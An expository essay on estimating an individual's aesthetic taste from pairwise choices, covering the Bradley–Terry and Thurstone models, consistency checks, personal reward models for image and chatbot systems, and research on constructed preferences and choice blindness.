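# Learning one person's taste from pairwise choices

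## What it means to learn taste from pairwise choices

Pairwise choice is a way of measuring what a person likes. She is repeatedly shown two things and picks the one she likes better. Psychologists have used such choices since at least the 1920s, food scientists use them to compare recipes, and companies that build image generators now use them to fit a system to a single customer. All of them hope to use the choices to learn the person's taste, meaning her pattern of likes within a category such as paintings, wines or prose.

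Suppose someone is ranking pictures on the website of Midjourney, whose system makes images from written descriptions. She sees a foggy harbour beside a crowded market and clicks the harbour. After enough clicks, the system has a profile of her. If she then asks for a cat in a field of poppies, without specifying the light, palette or composition, the system can choose them to match the kinds of pictures she has preferred. Without a profile, it generally uses the combined preferences of the whole user community, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. Midjourney's *Personalization* documents an early version of the feature that let one user borrow another's profile by typing a code.

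In *Profiles and Moodboards*, Midjourney asks for 40 ratings to begin with and promises a profile that is "fairly stable by 200", with some further improvement at 2,000. The announcement includes no measurements to support this, and "stable" could mean several things, since a profile may stop changing and still not match the person's taste.

### From choices to scores

Instead of choosing between pairs, a person could give each item a mark out of ten. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) explained that one taster spreads marks over the whole scale while another uses only a small part of it, and that marks also depend on the other samples present. He quoted two food technologists who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick", because a wide difference between two samples would shrink once a better third sample joined them. Choosing between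 two samples doesn't require a scale and is easier on the palate. However, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 190 for twenty pictures to 4,950 for a hundred, and some people find the choosing unpleasant. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* presents a newer interface, a scrolling list of images, partly as a way to avoid feeling anxious about one-on-one comparisons.

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for taste testing, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same thing for chess in 1929, as Bradley points out in *Paired Comparisons* (1982). Each item gets a positive number, its "worth", and the chance of choosing A over B is A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. Take the logarithm of each worth, call it the liking score u, and the rule becomes

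P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Two items with equal scores split the choices evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better-liked item about 73% of the choices, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding five to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no meaningful zero, and the scores could be the same for a person who loves all the pictures and one who dislikes them all and keeps picking the less bad one.

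Nobody observes the scores, so the analyst looks for the set of scores that would have made the observed choices most probable. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%, and the fitted worths, 0.519 and 0.108, imply 83%. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but their worths, 0.229 and 0.143, imply that version 3 would win about 62% of the time. The method is attractive because, if the model holds, a modest number of choices predicts many choices that no one has made.

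The fitted scores depend only on which pairs she saw and how often each item won in total, not on which items it beat. If she picks the harbour every time it appears, no finite score is high enough for it. If all her choices follow a single ranking, they determine the order of the pictures but not the distances between them, because the distances are estimated from her inconsistency. Analysts usually handle both problems by adding a penalty that pulls extreme scores back towards the middle, and the distances then depend partly on the penalty.

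The psychologist Louis Thurstone had reached a very similar rule in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, by thinking about the person instead of the items. He assumed that a picture's impression on her varies from look to look, scattering around a typical value in a bell curve, and that she picks whichever picture strikes her more strongly at that moment. In the simplest version, Case V, the impressions of all items scatter equally and independently, so the chance of a choice follows the normal curve, whereas Bradley and Terry use the logistic curve. The two curves give nearly the same answers in practice, and Bradley compares choosing between them to choosing between logits and probits, two nearly equivalent tools in biological testing.

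Thurstone attributes wavering choices to variation in the impression each item makes on the observer. The impressions of two items may not be independent, since a generous mood may raise both and a very fine item may make the other look worse. He also meant his law of comparative judgment to apply first of all to a single observer who judges each pair many times, which few people will do for 190 pairs of pictures. He called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". Anyone can fit scores to a set of choices, but doing so doesn't show that the scores correspond to a quantity in the person.

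### Loops

If each item has one score, a person's preferences should rank the items in a single order. The preferences should then be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A circular triad is a set of three choices that violates transitivity, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. In a 1953 paper, Bradley credits Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith with using the number of circular triads to measure one judge's consistency.

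People produce loops, though far fewer than random clicking would. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, had 145 people choose between all 190 pairs of 20 abstract paintings. Twenty paintings contain 1,140 groups of three. The three choices within a group have eight possible outcomes, two of which are loops, so someone clicking at random should produce about 285 loops, also called circular triads. The participants averaged 39. The researchers dropped the data of one participant who produced 279.

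A loop does not by itself refute the Bradley–Terry model, because the model makes only the underlying scores transitive and makes each choice probabilistic. If three pictures have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a person who follows the model exactly will still produce a circular triad about one time in eight. Whether chance explains all the loops in real people's choices is disputed. For the paintings, the model fitted the preferences of the remaining 144 people well, but Kattner and Gast pooled everyone's choices before fitting it, so the resulting scale could be accurate for the group without describing any one member.

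### Reward models

A table of scores is enough for twenty paintings, but an image generator can keep producing new pictures that nobody has compared. A reward model can score these because it computes the score from the item itself. It is a trained model, usually a neural network, that takes in a picture or a piece of text and returns a number for how much people are likely to prefer it. The training often uses the Bradley–Terry rule unchanged. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe the standard method, in which developers adjust the network until the score gaps make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They also give the standard complaint that if one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse, a shared model gives both answers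 about the same score and satisfies neither user.

Bradley and Terry had already encountered this problem in 1952, when two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. When their choices were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20, and the test for a difference between diets found almost no evidence of one (a chi-square of 1.07, where about 6 would count as significant). The test for disagreement between the judges gave about 8.5, which is significant, so pooling had hidden the judges' differing preferences.

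Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of a reward model. People choose between outputs of a generating model, such as two answers to the same question, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The generating model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the generating model unchanged, draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods use the reward model's scores in place of people's judgments of the new outputs, so mistakes in the scores affect which outputs are favored.

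A personal reward model is a reward model fitted or adjusted to one person. Training a whole network on one person's clicks is rarely practical because one person supplies too few of them. Lee and colleagues note that users in one common dataset average 5.7 conversations each. Methods therefore tend to use other people's choices as well. In the family of methods that Lee and colleagues build on, each answer gets a handful of basic scores that are the same for everyone, perhaps one for conciseness and one for formality. Each person has her own weights on these scores, which are never negative and add up to one. Suppose one answer scores 2 for conciseness and 0 for formality, and another scores 0 and 1. For a reader with weights of 0.8 on conciseness and 0.2 on formality, the totals are 1.6 and 0.2, and she should choose the concise answer about 80% of the time. If her weights were swapped,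 she should choose it about 40% of the time.

This saving depends on a strong assumption, that her taste is a blend of ingredients found in other people. The weights cannot be negative, so the method can represent someone who dislikes formality only if one of the shared scores already rewards informality. For images, *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes PAMELA, a system that uses 15 pictures a new user has rated to build her profile from a mix of five people's profiles in its training data. The data can also limit personalization. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) points out that Pick-a-Pic, the most widely used collection of image pairs, was designed to capture general preferences and shows little that is distinctive of any one user.

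### The same answer, and an answer to the right question

Reliability means getting the same result when a measurement is repeated. For pairwise choices, the simplest measure of reliability is retest agreement, the share of pairs on which a person makes the same choice when asked again. A measurement is valid if it measures what one meant to measure, in this case what the person likes. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable even though its readings are wrong.

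In Kattner and Gast's study of paintings, how stable taste appears depends on what is compared. Participants also rated each of the 20 paintings from −10 to +10, once before the 190 choices and once after. The paintings' average ratings correlated at 0.92 between the two rounds, so their order changed little, but the overall mean rose from −0.32 to 0.56. Because these are averages over 144 people, many individuals could have changed their minds in ways that cancelled out, despite the high correlation.

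Validity is harder to check because there is no better measure of the person's liking to compare her choices with. Thurstone's first requirement in 1927 was to specify what the judge is judging, and Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, insisted that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object. A person asked "Which do you like better?" may instead pick the picture that looks more skilful, or the one she would hang in the hall. Her choices could then be highly repeatable and free of loops but still reflect something other than her liking. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone took pride in his method's formal checks of internal consistency, which are useful but cannot detect this problem.

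The wording of the question may matter a great deal. In *Correct for Whom?* (2023), Goree, Khoo and Crandall took photographs that already had published scores for aesthetic quality and asked 165 people which of two they "enjoy more". Participants could also answer that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither, or found the two too different to compare. Scores calculated from these answers had a correlation of only 0.27 with the published ones. Most photographs appeared in only about three pairs, so the new scores are noisy, and noise alone lowers a correlation. I would therefore not conclude that enjoyment and aesthetic quality are nearly unrelated. Still, the published scores would have been a very poor measure of what these people enjoy.

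### Three ways to go wrong

If our picture-ranker prefers the harbour to a portrait on Monday but the portrait on Friday, at least three different things could have happened.

She may have a settled preference that one of the two answers doesn't reflect. Perhaps her finger slipped, or she was tired and clicked without looking (a lapse), or she tends to favour whichever picture appears on the left (position bias). Random slips average out with more choices, and position bias does too if each picture appears equally often on both sides.

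Both answers may instead be accurate, and the problem may be the use of a single score. She may have been judging colour on Monday and the face on Friday, with no fixed way of weighing one against the other. One number per picture can't represent that, and collecting more choices would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. Kattner and Gast found a mild version of this problem when they repeated their study with photographs of faces. The Bradley–Terry model failed on the pooled choices until they included the sex of the face as a separate consideration.

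The remaining possibility is that her taste changed. She may have come to like portraits between Monday and Friday, perhaps because the ranking task kept showing them to her. In that case, each answer was right on the day she gave it, and their average doesn't describe her taste on either day. The rise in the painting ratings could be a change of this kind, since people often come to like what they see repeatedly, but the participants could equally have changed how they used the rating scale.

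People who study taste disagree about what usually causes someone to reverse a choice, and a single reversal looks the same under each of three views. Some think a person has a stable scale of liking, which her choices reveal with some noise. Others think that asking the question partly creates the choice, so some of what her answers seem to reveal did not exist before she was asked. A third group accepts that taste is real and lasting but thinks a single score fitted to pairs is the wrong way to represent it.

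## The view that taste is a stable scale which choices reveal

On the simplest view, the woman ranking pictures already preferred the harbour to the portrait before anyone asked her. If she later reverses that choice, the reversal is noise, and asking her more often corrects for it.

This view allows that people disagree about beauty and may be unable to explain what they like. The best argument for it is that people give very different answers to the same questions about the same items, yet each person's answers resemble the ones they gave months earlier. Since everyone got the same questions, the differences must come from something lasting in each person. Much of the evidence for this involves plain rectangles.

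### Rectangles

In 1854 Adolph Zeising argued that the golden section governs the proportions of many masterpieces. A rectangle has this proportion when its long side is about 1.618 times its short side. The German psychologist Gustav Fechner tested the idea on ordinary people. In his 1876 chapter, *Verschiedene Versuche, eine Grundform der Schönheit aufzustellen*, he asked which shapes please people regardless of purpose or meaning. A blank rectangle suits that question because it represents nothing.

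Fechner laid ten white rectangles of equal area on a black table and asked people to pick the one they liked most. The rectangles ranged from a square to a shape two and a half times as long as it was wide. *Experimental approach to the study of beauty* (Vico-Prieto, Cagigas and colleagues, 2016) reports that 35% of the 347 answers went to the golden rectangle and about 20% to each of its two neighbours. According to *The rise of golden numberism* (2026), Fechner concluded only that a range of rectangles pleased most, though people have often misreported his result as a victory for the golden section.

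Each person named a favourite only once, so the results can't show whether the people who picked the golden rectangle firmly preferred it while others firmly preferred something else, or whether everyone shared the same faint preference and wavered around it. In the second case, there would have been hardly any personal taste to learn. Angier did ask people repeatedly in 1903, as Vico-Prieto and colleagues recount. Nine participants each divided a line "at the most pleasing place" 72 times, and only two regularly chose the golden section.

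The American psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that reports of average preferences had made people look more alike than they are. For *Individual Differences in Judgments of the Beauty of Simple Forms* (1917), he had 200 college students, nearly all of them women, rank twelve rectangles by how much they liked them. The overall favourite was about 1.8 times as tall as it was wide, but only 15% of the students put it first, and three put it last. More than half put the least popular rectangle last, but nine put it first. People also disagreed about triangles, crosses and more elaborate designs, and they disagreed most about the designs.

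Thorndike wrote that any one person "may feel very decided preferences", but his method could not establish how decided they were. Each student ranked the shapes only once, and a ranking can't contain a loop, so even a student with no real preferences would have produced a consistent order. The rectangles also lay side by side from narrowest to widest, and Thorndike warned that people might respond differently to the same shapes in other surroundings.

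The psychologist Chris McManus returned to rectangles in 1980 with pairwise choices, which do allow inconsistent answers. McManus, Cook and Hunt (2010) report that the 1980 study found weak preferences in the population as a whole, but strong and stable preferences in individuals, which varied widely from person to person. They got the same result from 79 new participants choosing on a computer. They then used Q-mode factor analysis, which treats each person's pattern of likes as a mixture of a few typical patterns. They found two, one centred on near-squares and the other on elongated rectangles. People combined these in different ways, and some strongly disliked what others liked. Spehar, Walker and Taylor (2016) report in *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* that the two patterns explained 44% of the variability. The rest must be some mixture of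 finer personal differences and noise.

The team also looked for the source of these preferences in personality, attitudes to ambiguity and participation in the arts. They found no correlation with any of these and called the variability "entirely unexplained". The view can still be right, because a scale can be real even if its source is unknown.

The claim of stability rests on very few people. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) describes the retests. In McManus's 1980 study, four adults showed rather strong consistency over about two years, though he did not give the test in quite the same way both times. In the later work, nine adults repeated the task after roughly five months, and their two sets of rectangle preferences correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 on average. Random clicking would have given a correlation near zero.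 If the noise in the two sessions was unrelated, about two-thirds of the variation in a person's first set of results remained five months later.

Rectangles are an easy case, however. They differ mainly in one respect, so a participant facing a long series of them could follow a rule such as "pick the squarer one" without caring about any of the shapes. Her choices would contain few loops, and they would be similar on a retest if she remembered the rule or came up with it again.

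### Twenty paintings

Choices between paintings are harder to make by a simple rule. Kattner and Gast chose five works each by Jean Dubuffet, André Masson, Robert Motherwell and John Wells, all fairly abstract and of similar complexity, and only one of the 145 participants correctly named a painter. The 190 choices and two rounds of ratings took about twelve minutes. Participants averaged 39 loops, which is low given that twenty items allow up to 330. On Kendall's scale of consistency, where 1 means no loops and 0 means as many as possible, the average participant scored about 0.88.

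The pooled choices were orderly too. In all but two of 1,140 groups of three, if most people preferred A to B and most preferred B to C, then most also preferred A to C. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the gaps between scores to add up from pair to pair. Its predictions differed from the observed percentages by no more than chance would explain (a misfit statistic of 164.4, where about 171 is typical of a correct model; p = 0.63). The most popular painting, a Wells, had a fitted worth 16.6 times that of the least popular, a Dubuffet.

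The participants' ratings give the view its best support. The average rating of a painting rose with the logarithm of its worth, and this relation accounted for 89% of the variation in the ratings before the choices and 97% afterwards. Before the choices, the averages ran from −3.1 for the Dubuffet to 3.4 for the Wells, and each doubling of worth went with about 1.6 points on the rating scale. Kattner and Gast conclude that nobody should take the ratings at face value, since a rating of 4 does not mean twice the liking of a 2. But the logarithm of the worth is the liking score, so the average ratings lie close to a straight line when plotted against the liking scores. Rating and choosing are quite different tasks, but they led to nearly the same scale, as they should if people were consulting the same likes in both.

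One score per item was not enough to explain the pooled choices between photographs of faces (p = 0.003). The 197 participants saw every pair from a set of ten male and ten female faces, all young and white with neutral expressions. They were only a little less consistent than before, averaging 53 loops. An elimination-by-aspects model fit the choices better. In this model, someone can choose an item for a feature that the other lacks, here the sex of the face, and features that both items share have no effect.

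Kattner and Gast also fitted the plain Bradley–Terry model to female and male participants separately, and it described both groups well. The original failure may therefore have come from mixing women and men whose scales differed, and one score per face may have been enough for every individual. However, splitting the sample also makes a bad fit harder to detect, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

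### A scale for a group and a scale for a person

Pooling can also make the model succeed when it shouldn't. Suppose a hundred people compare a square, a medium rectangle and a long one, and each person always makes the same choice between any two shapes. Forty people like the square best, then the medium, then the long one, and another forty have the opposite order. The remaining twenty like the medium rectangle best and are evenly split on which of the other two they prefer.

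In the pooled choices, the medium rectangle beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and the square and the long one tie. The Bradley–Terry model fits these numbers exactly, with a worth of 1.5 for the medium rectangle and 1 for each of the others. Yet eighty of the hundred people prefer some other rectangle to the one at the top of this scale. The 60% also describes only the group, since nobody here picks the medium rectangle six times in ten.

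The same goes for the sixteenfold ratio between the Wells and the Dubuffet, which Kattner and Gast take to mean that people liked the Wells more than sixteen times as much. In the direct comparison, 137 of the 144 people chose the Wells. The count would have been the same if each of them had only slightly preferred it. The ratio measures how close people were to unanimous and gives little information about how strongly any of them felt.

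A pooled model can fit perfectly even when no one has a scale. Suppose half the people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Every pair then splits evenly, and the model fits with three equal scores. The loop counts rule this out for the paintings, because Kattner and Gast counted loops separately for each person. Most participants had something close to a personal order during those twelve minutes. But each participant saw each pair only once, so the study can't show whether she would have made the same choices again, or whether the Bradley–Terry rule describes how often her choices would have varied.

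The correlation of 0.92 between the two rounds of average ratings also gives little support to the view that each person's taste is stable. Individual ratings of the most and least popular paintings had a standard deviation of more than 4 points. Averaging over 144 people reduces that scatter to about a third of a point, while the averages spanned 6.5 points. The averages would therefore have correlated strongly even if each person's departures from the group in the second round had been unrelated to those in the first.

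Group averages have misled researchers about rectangles much as in the imaginary example. *The Psychological Approach to the "Golden Section"* (Ohta and Nakajima, 1989) describes a 1974 experiment in which Godkewitsch had 165 adults rank rectangles from one of three overlapping ranges of proportions. In each range, shapes near the middle got the best average rank, while people's first choices clustered at the two ends. The golden rectangle therefore did well on average when it was in the middle of the range. Critics objected that the longer rectangles were also larger. When Piehl asked 120 people in 1978 to compare every pair from a set with equal areas, the golden rectangle ranked highest. So the group preference may be real but could still be a poor guide to what any one person likes.

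Spehar and colleagues found a similar split with computer-made textures that varied from jagged to smooth. As a group, their 278 observers liked the intermediate textures best, but only about half of them followed that pattern. Roughly a fifth liked textures more the smoother they were, another fifth liked them more the more jagged they were, and the rest had no clear preference. In a second experiment, people tended to keep their own pattern across different kinds of image, including versions reduced to bare outlines. This consistency across images that looked quite different is better evidence for a personal scale than any fit to pooled data.

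### What more choices should do

If a person has a stable scale and her errors are random, more choices should keep reducing the error in her estimated scores toward zero. Suppose the true gap between two pictures is 1, which means she picks the one she likes better 73% of the time. The typical error in the estimated gap is roughly 0.7 after ten choices between them, 0.36 after forty and 0.07 after a thousand. Quadrupling the number of choices halves the error. This assumes that she judges the pictures afresh each time, but someone who sees the same two pictures forty times will begin to remember her answers. In practice, the extra choices therefore have to come from many different pairs.

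Even so, predictions of single choices would not become perfect. Someone who knew the gap exactly would still be wrong about that pair 27% of the time. But the error in the scores should vanish, and with it any difference between the scores from two large batches of her choices.

The rectangle retests allow a more exact prediction. Suppose the correlation of about 0.65 over five months fell short of 1 only because each session was noisy. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which is standard in psychological testing, four times as many choices per session should then raise the correlation to about 0.88, and ten times as many to about 0.95. If it levelled off at 0.7 instead, the remaining disagreement could not be random error within the sessions. A defender of the view could reply that her taste had slowly changed, and that a scale may be real without being permanent. That is reasonable over five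 months, but much less so if the correlation levelled off at the same value when the two sessions were an hour apart.

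## The view that the question partly makes the preference

If the woman's picture rankings from two sessions an hour apart kept disagreeing no matter how many choices each session contained, she may not have had a settled ranking before she started choosing. She looked at the harbour and the portrait, noticed the light in one and the expression in the other, and chose one. Another time, she might have noticed something else. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering.

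The psychologist Paul Slovic opens *The Construction of Preference* (1995) with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first umpire's position matches the view that choices reveal a stable scale with some noise. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third, whose position matches the view that people form preferences as they answer. They do this by various methods, not at random. They might start from a prominent number and adjust it, choose by the most important feature, or ignore whatever the options share. The method depends partly on the question, so two questions that ought to get the same answer may not.

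### When choosing and pricing disagree

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Slovic describes an experiment in which he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered two bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the one with the big prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other. This is called a preference reversal, in which people rank the same options in opposite orders depending on how they are asked.

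In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding, but none of the thirteen objections they considered explained the reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Nobody loses money by preferring the harbour on Monday and the portrait on Friday, so people have no such pressure to keep their tastes consistent.

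Slovic traces most reversals to people overpricing the bet with the big prize. Stating a price in dollars draws their attention to the dollars on offer. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Choices are also biased, towards whichever feature seems most important. Given two road-safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. Slovic suggests that people need a reason for their choice, and the most important feature is an easy one to give.

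Pairwise choices between pictures could therefore exaggerate the importance of an obvious feature, such as the subject, over subtler ones. But Slovic makes his claim about decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and his examples often require people to trade one number against another, which judging a painting doesn't. In his early work with Lichtenstein, ratings of how attractive a bet was also behaved more like choices than like prices. And in Kattner and Gast's study of paintings, average ratings closely matched the scale fitted to choices. Preference reversals prove that different ways of asking can produce different orderings, but they are weak evidence that choosing and rating do so for pictures.

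### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and some Belgian chocolates. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for it. Some answers could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Those with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The effect of an earlier number on a later judgement is called anchoring, and it appeared here even though the number was irrelevant to the product.

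Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one. To explain this, Ariely and his co-authors suppose that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine. If she is asked whether she would pay $25, which is inside the range, she has no firm basis for an answer and says yes for some passing reason. She then treats that answer as a precedent and values a better wine at more than $25.

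The effect persisted even when people had already experienced what they were pricing. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant tone. Most of them then considered whether they would hear it again for a set payment, which was 10 cents for one group and 50 cents for another. All of them then named the payment they would require to hear tones of different lengths. These payments averaged 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. In both groups, people asked for more money to hear longer tones.

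Each group's prices formed a sensible scale on their own, so the anchor's influence was visible only when the experimenters compared people who had started from different numbers. Testing taste by counting loops has the same problem. As Ariely and colleagues point out, someone who remembers her earlier choices and wants to be consistent will never violate transitivity, even if her first choices were arbitrary. A participant only has to remember that she has started favouring the darker paintings, not all 190 of her choices, which nobody could keep in mind. The low number of loops in Kattner and Gast's study therefore doesn't show that participants had an order of preference before they saw the first pair.

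Two of the experiments also offer some support for pairwise choice. In one, social security numbers moved the average price of listening to a tone from $3.55 to $5.76, but had no detectable effect on where people ranked the tone among eleven annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. In the other, the anchor made no clear difference to whether people would rather hear the tone or have a finger squeezed in a vise, although with 44 participants only a large effect would have shown up. Perhaps anchors mostly affect how people turn their likes into numbers.

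The last experiment makes that harder to believe. Fifty-nine people first considered whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or hear the tone, which lasted one minute for one group and three minutes for the other. They then chose between the drink and tones of many lengths. On average, the one-minute group would accept up to 82 seconds of the tone before preferring the drink, and the three-minute group up to 162 seconds. So the anchor moved choices between two experiences, with no money involved. However, the choices came in order of duration, so people were in effect looking for a point on a scale, which someone comparing two pictures doesn't need to do.

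Attempts to repeat the original work have found weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the tone experiment and found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. These results give little reason to expect an arbitrary number to triple what people will pay. The point about consistency still holds, because it requires only that an arbitrary start can lead to orderly answers, not that the effect is usually large.

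### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues study what they call choice blindness. In their 2005 experiment, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other before asking for reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants caught only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. In-Mind's *It's your choice!* argues that politeness is unlikely to explain why participants didn't mention the swaps, because many reported one swap but not the other two.

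In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) took the trick to a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose the one they preferred. They then sampled their choice again and explained it, but in half the trials the researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or the teas smelled of mango and Pernod, they detected no more than half. The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, reports that the detection rate did not change in a check on whether shoppers simply lacked motivation.

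Wu tried the same thing with the kind of data that developers use to train reward models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. Four times per person, the page that asked for a justification showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People objected to only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, but then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer himself as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

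These results cast doubt on checking a person's choices by asking her to explain them, but they cast less doubt on the choices themselves. A shopper could prefer cinnamon-apple nine times out of ten and still fail to notice a switch, because noticing depends on memory and attention as well as on liking. Wu's participants saw one answer with nothing to compare it with, and some of their justifications fitted the answer they had really chosen, although they never reported a swap. An experimenter has to offer the same pair again, rather than swap the result, to find out whether the original choice expressed a preference.

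### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, do look at repeated answers. Their paper, from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers should check whether people's responses are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. It sorts responses into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it.
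- A constructed preference draws on real considerations, but depends on which of them came to mind.
- A measurement artifact results from inattention, confusion about the task or misuse of the scale.
- A genuine preference reflects a real attitude or taste, which may still be unsettled.

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency: asking the same question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking about different items that involve the same value. They take large changes over time as a sign of non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences. None of the tests can detect when a person consistently answers a question other than the one asked.

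They applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

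We can't infer from these proportions how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases. They also assigned the labels by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Under that rule, a changed score for a greeting will nearly always count as a non-attitude, even if the person was careless with the slider.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. To test the effect of rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used three pairs of these requests that they considered equivalent. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version of it.

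The paper's most striking claim is that removing the least consistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, but the details in its appendix support a smaller number. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them scored a request above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (about 7%). The published figure appears to be the sum of the two, but only the first measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

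The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. But a theme can contain both mild and severe requests, and a careful rater should score them differently. Someone who gives everything in the theme a 90 will look more consistent than someone who reads each request closely. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

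Applying any of this to pictures is an inference, because both datasets consist of ratings, many of which concern harm or contested values. A person in a generous mood on Friday may score every answer 20 points higher without changing any choice between two of them. Rating a request about reactors also takes knowledge that most people lack and don't need in order to like a picture. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task. But the "Hello" case has an obvious counterpart in two nearly identical pictures of foggy harbours. If the woman has to pick one, she will, and her click will look the same as one that expresses a strong preference.

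### Formed on the spot, but still predictable

Pairwise choices can still be useful if much of this view is right. Suppose the person choosing has no stored preference for the harbour, but usually notices light first and likes it soft. She will form a new preference each time, and it will usually favour the harbour. Random-utility models, including Thurstone's and the Bradley–Terry model, describe this behaviour with a fixed score for each item plus a random part. If she picks the harbour over the portrait in 75% of contexts, the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is about 1.1 on a log-odds scale. The gap is the same whether she recalled an old preference or formed a new one each time, so this distinction may not matter for predicting her choices.

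Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but name two cases it doesn't cover. One is the non-attitude. If she saw the two foggy harbours many times, her choices would split evenly and the model would correctly give them equal scores. But people usually see each pair once, so the model treats an arbitrary click as a preference. A reward model can then learn a pattern where there is none. When Wu flipped half the training labels at random, which removed all the information about preference, the resulting scores still tended to favour longer answers.

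The other case is variation that follows something irrelevant, such as wording or position. Suppose she likes two pictures equally but picks whichever is on the left 60% of the time. If the harbour picture is always on the left, the model will give it a lead of about 0.4, and collecting more choices won't remove that lead. The model will predict her choices well while the harbour picture stays on the left, but not if it moves to the right.

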